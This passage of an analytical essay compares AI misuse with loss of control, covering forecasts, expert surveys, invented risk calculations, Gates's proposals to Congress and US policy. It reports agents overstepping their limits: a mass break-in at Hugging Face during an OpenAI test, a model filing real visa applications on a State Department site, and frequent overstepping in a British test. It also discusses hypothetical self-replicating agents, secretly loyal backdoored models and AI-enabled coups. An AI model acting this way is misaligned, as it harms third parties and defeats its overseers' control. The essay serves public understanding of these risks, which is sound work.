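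Shane Legg forecasts a less demanding milestone, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. On 25 November he gave it a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, so they have an interest in sounding confident. Legg's forecast is a little more credible because in 2023, before much of the present investment, he was already giving about even odds for 2028.

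Neither man was forecasting a loss of control, and human-level AI would not automatically cause one. Operators could easily stop a single agent as capable as an ordinary office worker if they were watching its computer and could unplug it. But companies would run many agents at once, and together these could be harder to control. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one evaluation, and about 700 of them carried out a break-in together that METR thinks lone agents of similar ability could not have matched in some respects.

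AI companies also have their most capable models before anyone else sees them. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Most of the public has to judge how far away loss of control is from the products on sale, and so will tend to think it is further away than it is.

### What "years away" would have to mean

"Years" means at least two, so Gates's statement implies that AI will not escape control before October 2028. That can prove true even if models keep misbehaving, as long as people continue to find out what their agents are doing in time and can still stop them.

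Gates's wording, "the big impact", also matters, because a loss of control could be permanent without being big. The Conficker worm, a program that began spreading between computers in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, though by then it did little harm. An AI agent that copied itself to rented servers and paid for them through petty fraud could be similarly hard to remove and almost as limited in its effects. If that happened next spring, Gates could still say that the big impact was years away, and he might be right. But most people would feel that something important had changed, because nobody could count on the copy continuing to do so little harm.

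On this reading, his forecast is more likely true than false. The agents of 2026 made gross mistakes but stopped when people intervened, and simple precautions would have caught many of them sooner. The evidence gives less support to the reason Gates gave in September, that AI is still too weak to seize computers and resist being shut down. Agents had already seized computers by then. The only evidence about resisting shutdown is that no agent in these incidents is known to have tried, which doesn't show that an attempt would fail.

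A forecast that is probably right can also leave a risk that few people would accept. Legg gives a 65 per cent chance of Minimal AGI before 2028. If, once it exists, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of permanently losing control of it, the chance of that happening by the end of 2029 is about 2.6 per cent (0.65 × (1 − 0.98²)). Someone who said in October 2026 that loss of control was years away would then have a better than 97 per cent chance of being right. The 2 per cent is invented, and we cannot tell from the incidents of 2026 whether the real figure is ten times higher or lower.

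## Can the two dangers be separated and ranked?

The two dangers are hard to separate, and harder to rank, because a person and an AI system would both contribute to some of the worst harms AI could cause. Other cases clearly fall under one or the other, such as ordinary theft with AI, which is misuse, or an agent disobeying a careful operator, which is a failure of control.

One way to separate the two dangers is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the person or the AI had behaved differently. If the French-speaking activist had wanted something harmless from Claude, the political parties would have kept their data, so that harm came from the person. If OpenAI's agents had done only what the researchers wanted, they would have left Hugging Face alone, so that harm came mainly from the system. The answer is less clear in other cases.

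### Agents released on purpose

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, trains it not to refuse requests, and tells it to make money by any means, copy itself to other machines and ignore anyone who tries to stop it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) counts the deliberate spreading of uncontrolled agents as malicious use, which is reasonable because a person chose the aim and removed the limits. But the system finds the money, picks the victims and keeps itself running. After a week its owner may be unable to stop it, and everyone else would then face the kind of escaped AI that Gates called years away.

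An agent needs the same abilities to survive on its own whether a person ordered it to or its training went wrong. If those abilities are years off, so is this kind of misuse. Once they exist, an agent could escape control without any mistake by its developer, because someone might order it to. In 2023 an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web and posted on Twitter, but it was too weak to do harm. Training the leading models to behave well would not stop someone from giving the same order to a more capable open-weight model.

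### Harm beyond the instructions

OpenAI's badly built test and poor monitoring contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had no malicious intent. Knowing whether the cause was malice or carelessness would have been little help to Hugging Face during the attack, since it had to protect the same servers either way.

Cases like this move closer to misuse as operators learn what their agents tend to do. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs in the British test. Someone who knew this and ran the unchanged test five more times would have about a 69 per cent chance of seeing it overstep again (1 − 0.79⁵). That person would be accepting the risk of an attack without wanting one, which is recklessness in criminal law. Gates's contrast between bad people and AI getting out of control doesn't clearly cover this.

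A criminal can lose control of an agent too. Suppose an extortionist tells one to copy a hospital's records and threaten to publish them. The agent works out that the hospital will pay sooner if it can't treat anyone, so it locks the computers in intensive care, and two patients die. The extortionist is responsible for the theft and for starting the agent, but never asked it to lock the computers. Safeguards that made the agent refuse the job would have prevented both harms, while making it follow instructions more closely would have prevented only the deaths.

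Removing safeguards might even make such escalation more likely. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also led it to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. A criminal who trains a model to help with crime may therefore make it worse behaved in general rather than more obedient. But this was a laboratory result, and criminals have reason to abandon tools they can't rely on.

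Because the categories mix in this way, describing a danger by several features can be more useful than assigning it to a single category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes this approach.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a catastrophe in which AI does exactly what the people controlling it want. As in gradual disempowerment, the danger is that rulers would no longer need people's work, but here a small group uses AI soldiers and officials to seize a country quickly. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt this, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

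A head of state might insist that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, since some past coups needed only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

The head of an AI company might instead build a *secret loyalty* into its models, so that they seem to serve the public but work for one person. If AI does the company's research, each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy a model that has it. Researchers have already built models that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears, although hiding a lasting loyalty from a suspicious army would be much harder. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan the coup, design weapons or break into military systems.

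These plots are hard to classify as misuse, even though all the malice comes from people, because Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that the developer did not intend, and here the developer's chief may intend it. Gates's complaint about people who remove the safeguards does not fit well either, because the culprit may be the person who decides what the safeguards are. A secretly loyal model is even harder to classify, because it is aligned with the executive who built it rather than the general who deploys it. Whether anyone has lost control therefore depends on which of them counts as responsible for the model.

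The plot also requires AI that will reliably obey one person against almost everyone else. If developers can't build that, the conspirators may give control of an army to a system that keeps it, and the coup becomes an AI takeover. This risk should deter a careful conspirator, but an overconfident one might try anyway.

Reducing one danger can therefore increase the other. An AI system that always obeys its operator is unlikely to escape control, but it is ideal for a coup. Training it to refuse unlawful orders would hinder conspirators, but would also require it to sometimes put its own judgment above that of the person in charge. Developers can reduce this conflict by training systems to refuse such orders without resisting shutdown or retraining. Even then, conspirators who control the training can retrain the system to obey them.

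A coup of this kind would need AI that surpasses top experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, so it may be no closer than a serious loss of control. Gates's claim that misuse comes first fits fraud and hacking much better than it fits a coup.

### A worked ranking

The figures in this example are invented. Misuse has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills either a million or a billion people. Loss of control has no chance of causing a catastrophe for the first five years, then a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing all eight billion people.

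| Danger | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year, years 1–5 | Expected deaths a year, from year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, smaller attack | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Misuse, larger attack | 2% | 1 billion | 20 million | 20 million |
| Loss of control | 0, then 0.1% | 8 billion | 0 | 8 million |

If the attack would kill a million people, misuse causes more expected deaths than loss of control for the first five years. After that, loss of control causes 400 times as many expected deaths a year as misuse, and its cumulative total overtakes that of misuse within five days. Misuse is still the more likely catastrophe in every year, and it remains 20 times as likely even after year five.

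If the attack would kill a billion people, misuse ranks first in every year. From year six, it ranks first only if the toll is above 400 million (8 million ÷ 0.02). Gates has spoken of both "hundreds of millions" and a billion deaths, so his figures don't clearly settle the order from that year on.

A 2 per cent yearly chance of a billion deaths is far above what forecasters expect. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people) within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. A 2 per cent yearly chance adds up to almost 8 per cent over four years (1 − 0.98⁴).

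Even for the smaller attack, 2 per cent is probably too high. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain abilities. Many such epidemics would kill fewer than a million people.

The invented figure for loss of control may also be too high. It adds up to about a 7 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of any AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. Those estimates include catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

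### What expected deaths leave out

Extinction may be worse than the deaths alone, because it also prevents all later generations from living. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the first war and peace. In the example, anyone who considers extinction more than two and a half times as bad as eight billion deaths would rank loss of control first from year six, even against the larger attack. However, an engineered disease might also cause extinction, in which case the same adjustment would apply to misuse.

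Counting expected deaths can miss a catastrophe altogether. If people permanently lost control of AI but it kept them alive and comfortable, the death toll would be zero. It could also be close to zero if a dictator used AI to rule forever. Most people would still consider both outcomes terrible, but they would disagree about how many deaths each was equivalent to.

The table also leaves out how long prevention takes. Suppose again that a remedy for loss of control takes eight years to develop. If work starts today, people face the danger in years six, seven and eight. If it starts a year later, they also face it in year nine, which adds 8 million expected deaths. That is more than the 20,000 deaths expected this year from the smaller attack, but fewer than the 20 million a year expected from the larger one.

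The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Loss of control ranks above the smaller attack from year six onward unless its yearly chance is below one in 400,000. But nobody has evidence that can distinguish one in 400,000 from one in a thousand for an event that has never happened, so the ranking is less secure than it looks. By the same reasoning, almost any imaginable threat to all of humanity would outrank a real threat to a million people. This kind of calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding how a government should divide its budget.

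Estimates of the total danger also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When people at a Harvard event answered a slightly different version of the question, the median fell between 40 and 60 per cent. That gap is very large, even considering that the Harvard group had chosen to attend an event about the subject and answered after more than two years of further progress in AI.

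### Asking experts about both dangers

The best recent comparison comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated how likely five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They did this by dividing 100 points among the levels, according to MIT FutureTech, which published the wording. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as global democratic collapse.

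On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and about 17 per cent from AI pursuing its own goals. For power centralisation, a category that includes much more than coups, the average was 18 per cent. Misuse therefore ranked only narrowly above misaligned AI, and the uncertainty range for weapons and cyberattacks, about 15 to 27.5 per cent, includes the estimate for misaligned AI. The gap is much smaller than one would expect from Gates's contrast between a present danger and one that is years away.

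The experts ranked the two risks in the same order when they assumed that pragmatic, cost-effective measures were in place. They put the risk at 12 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks and 9 per cent from misaligned AI. Both estimates fell by a little under half, so they give little reason to think that either risk is much easier to reduce than the other.

These answers can't show which danger has more expected deaths, because an attack that kills a million people and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines AI pursuing its own goals as AI that acts against ethical standards or human goals. People might still be able to stop such AI, so this category is not the same as loss of control. Another category, dangerous capabilities, got the highest figure, 21.5 per cent, but it covers harm from malicious people,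 misaligned systems and accidents.

Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do, and these experts' estimates do look high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave at most a one in four chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a nearly one in four chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone.

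Misuse leads more clearly when researchers name a single worry. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers a survey of about 4,000 AI researchers. Eleven per cent named malicious use and 10 per cent named misuse, while 3 per cent named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. But that 3 per cent excludes researchers who consider loss of control the second-greatest danger and those who fear a loss of control that people survive.

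The result also depends on how finely a survey divides each danger. In August 2020, two years before ChatGPT, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely different causes would be if AI did lead to an existential catastrophe (Clarke and colleagues, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The median probabilities for misuse, for war and for each of three kinds of misaligned AI were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each researcher's answers for the three kinds of misaligned AI, the median total was 50 per cent. If they had offered three kinds of misuse and only one of misaligned AI, the same researchers might have seemed much more worried about misuse.

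## What each view asks governments and companies to do

Gates's proposals deal with both misuse and loss of control. On 4 December 2026, he published an open letter to the incoming US Congress proposing seven steps for its first 100 days. He called it "totally misleading" to compare AI with personal computers and the internet, as he had done in 2023.

### Seven steps for Congress

*Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (Tahir, 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps Gates proposes. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) adds what he would forbid companies to do with their most powerful models.

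| Step | What Gates asks Congress to do | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI in its own work, such as summarising bills and analysing budgets | Neither |
| 2 | Fund trials of AI in public services, keeping human help for people who need it | Neither |
| 3 | Create one office in the executive branch to direct AI policy | Both |
| 4 | Track job losses, retrain workers and change tax law to favour employment over automation | Neither |
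| 5 | Make companies share safety tests before release and report incidents, and ban powerful models whose safeguards people can remove | Both |
| 6 | Set standards for AI companions that children use, including age checks | Neither |
| 7 | Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and build an early warning system | Misuse |

Gates's steps address loss of control only alongside other risks. Step five would require developers to test for it as well as for biological and cyber risks. This fits the reading that his CNN remarks were about timing, because he wants the government to start checking now for a danger he expects later. The ban on removable safeguards is aimed mainly at criminals, while incident reports would cover both misuse and loss of control.

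Step four, under which Congress would also consider reserving jobs such as teaching for humans, does nothing about a disobedient AI system but could slow gradual disempowerment. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, quotes Gates's warning about jobs that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late". People who put loss of control first say the same about their own concern, so his reasoning applies more widely than he may have intended.

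Step seven bears on AI escaping control as well as on misuse. Gates wants better defences against AI agents that attack by themselves, which would help whether or not anybody had sent them. He also wants to encourage companies to replace vulnerable human-written code with secure code written by AI. That would make attacks harder for criminals, but it would also mean trusting AI systems to write the software that banks and power grids run on. If one of those systems were misaligned, it could leave flaws that human reviewers might miss.

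### A slowdown he would support but does not expect

Gates told members of Congress that he no longer wants AI to advance as fast as possible, but he did not ask them to slow it down. In August he had written that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI globally. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes his reason for not expecting such a plan: "The geopolitical and economic incentives are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead."

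A company or government could want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first, so an agreement would need a way for each side to check that the others were keeping to it.

Several influential people say they want something like this. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have supported a global body to monitor and pace AI development, but that competition has mostly pushed such proposals aside. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies about a call from their own leading scientists for an international "pause button", according to his office. Gates has promised his support, but the promise doesn't commit him to anything until somebody produces a plan he finds credible.

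For now, Gates has asked for something easier than a slowdown. Fried reports that he wants the United States to cooperate with other countries, including China, on AI's cyber and biological risks, and to make progress by the time Trump hosts next year's G7 summit. A pandemic or an attack on banks would hurt both the United States and China, so they can agree to prevent these without either giving up a lead, whereas a slowdown would require more of whichever country thinks it is ahead.

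Even people who worry only about misuse have a reason to want any slowdown to be global. Suppose the leading companies pause for six months while open-weight developers, who are six months behind, keep working. By the end of the pause, criminals can download models as good as any that defenders have. Without the pause, criminals would have got those models on the same date, but defenders would have had better ones.

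### What follows from each diagnosis

If malicious people are the main danger, developers and governments need to keep dangerous abilities away from them and make their attacks fail. Developers can test how much a model helps a beginner with dangerous biology, then limit who gets that help. For example, a company might answer a question from a verified vaccine laboratory but refuse the same question from an anonymous account.

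Governments can also add checks outside the AI system. Firms that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and verify the customer's identity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that the three companies' chief executives asked Congress in June for more safeguards against biological weapons. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed a bill on screening DNA orders. Screening is a good idea, although AI companies have an obvious interest in rules that fall on another industry. It works whichever model an attacker used, including one with no safeguards, and it would also hinder an AI system that tried to order a virus for itself. It works badly if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

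Faster patching has a similar advantage, because no one can exploit a flaw once it is fixed. It would most help the small firms and hospitals that are slowest to install fixes, and they may need money and staff more than further warnings.

If AI systems themselves are the main danger, keeping them away from criminals is not enough, because a developer's own staff could trigger the harm by running an ordinary test. The most direct remedy is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend even when nobody is checking. Nobody knows how long this research will take, so people who consider loss of control the more pressing danger also want AI development to slow down. They want outside scrutiny as well, so that the public does not have to rely on a company's own assurances that its models are safe.

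The companies accept some of this. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the Senate's leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They argued that the government must set the standards because technology companies cannot be trusted to write their own rules. If a company writes the standard it is audited against, a clean audit shows only that it kept its own promises.

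Incident reporting is cheaper than an audit and can help other companies learn from a failure before anyone gets hurt. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them. Airlines report near misses so that other airlines can avoid crashes. Similarly, a developer who read about the visa applications could check whether its own agents look for the real website when a practice page fails to load.

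Incident reports would also help against misuse, since a gang that one company has banned can open an account with another. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representative Moran drafted in June, would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Testing models and guarding their weights

Both camps want developers to test models before release. Both care about a model's ability to break into networks, because a criminal could use it and a misaligned agent would need it to escape. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation inspectors can ground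 an aircraft.

The two camps should disagree more than they do about when to test models. Criminals normally get access to a model when its developer releases it, so testing just before release is early enough to prevent misuse, but a misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer starts running it. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. In an August letter to the Treasury Secretary, Senator Jim Banks warned that unreleased models may fall outside existing oversight (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). If Congress adopts step five, it could close much of this gap by requiring tests before a company starts using a model internally.

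Testing for misuse can also cause a control incident, as it did at OpenAI and AISI. To find out what a criminal could do with a model, testers have to switch off the filters that a criminal would try to get around. They are then running a model that is capable of hacking and has fewer restraints than any version customers use. A law that requires more of these tests should also set rules for containing the models being tested.

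Guarding a model's weights also serves both purposes. A limit on how much data can leave the company's computers would hinder both a thief and a misaligned system that tried to copy itself out. But security staff usually plan for outside intruders, and an AI agent may already have access through passwords the company gave it. Someone worried about loss of control would want the company to guard against its own models as carefully as against spies.

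### Open-weight models

The two aims conflict most over access. Defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do, but a developer that publishes a model's weights to help defenders also makes the model available to criminals and cannot withdraw it later.

Many companies think the benefits of open AI models, which users can download and run themselves, are worth the risks. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an industry letter, dated 24 July, that urges the US to avoid broad restrictions on these models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, 2026, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). The signatories argue that open models widen access and give users more control. A hospital, for instance, can run one on its own machines without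 sending patients' records to another company. Some signatories would also profit, such as Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models.

MIRI (2024), the institute that Soares leads, had already made Gates's complaint about removable safeguards to the American government, although MIRI worries mainly about loss of control and Gates mainly about criminals.

A company can give defenders early access to a model on its own computers without publishing anything. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have it can fix 150 a month. If an equally skilled open-weight model appears six months later, 100 flaws remain for criminals to find. If it appears after three months, 550 remain. These figures are invented, but they show that a head start of a few months can be valuable and is easily lost.

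Gates has remarked that early safeguards assumed a single leading company. A company far ahead could hold a model back until banks and hospitals were ready. When several companies are close together and some publish their models' weights, one company's delay helps only until another catches up. AISI estimates that lag at four to seven months for two recent open-weight models, which suggests the extra time would be short.

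The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, which makes any American rule harder to design. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

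Gates wants to ban open models above a certain level of capability. The ban could satisfy both him and the chairmen only if the limit were high enough for American developers to match the Chinese models, but the law would then allow open models at least as capable as those that already worry Gates. A lower limit would give American companies that want a downloadable model another reason to choose a Chinese one.

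Neither proposal would do much about a criminal who has already downloaded a Chinese model. The chairmen's rule might protect federal agencies from spying or sabotage, but it would not affect extortion gangs, because they do not seek federal contracts. Gates's ban is worth adopting because it would keep American developers from publishing models more dangerous than those already available, but it would not stop Chinese developers from doing so. The ban would achieve far more if China adopted a similar one, so his call for cooperation with China is an important part of the proposal. Chinese companies win foreign customers by publishing their models and would not want to stop, but their government might still object to the release of a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

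People who put loss of control first have a further reason to support a ban, because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model. But a ban would also limit researchers outside the big companies, who need access to weights to study how models work internally, and some of that research is about alignment. Much of it can use models well below the most capable, though, and Gates's ban would not cover those.

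### Orders, accords and deadlines

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

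If so, it is licensing under rules that the public can't read. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. In a letter published in August, senators had asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set down in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). It may be sensible to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret, but it is harder to justify withholding whether officials test for loss of control at all.

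The government may also lack people to do the testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small federal centre for assessing new AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Under Gates's fifth step, companies would send their safety evaluations to the government, which would need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

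On 29 September Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline is a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

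The accord's internal controls and outside auditors are what people worried about loss of control have been asking for, although Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks before he signed it. These measures also fit his preference for self-governance, since the companies joined voluntarily and will choose and pay their own auditors. The White House is also moving toward incident reporting. Hoefer reports that its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

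Senate negotiators drafted a much stronger bill in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate that month opposed giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules, and wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could add to. Its objection is strongest if the federal rules turn out to be weak, because states could not then make up for them with their own laws.

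### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

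The release pause guards against misuse. The 14-day wait is aimed more at loss of control, because it gives staff time to notice bad behaviour before a model helps build its successor. The training delay could help with both, if better security prevents theft and better alignment makes the model safer to run. Four days later, Gates told Congress that he agreed with a recent essay by Amodei, presumably this one.

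In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. One likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped.

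The estimate does not cover what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its staff use them to find a serious hole in their monitoring, the delay will have been worth it even if no other company slows down. But the delay does very little to slow AI as a whole. If the effect grew in proportion to the delay, Anthropic would have to hold back training for about four years to postpone dangerous capabilities by three months.
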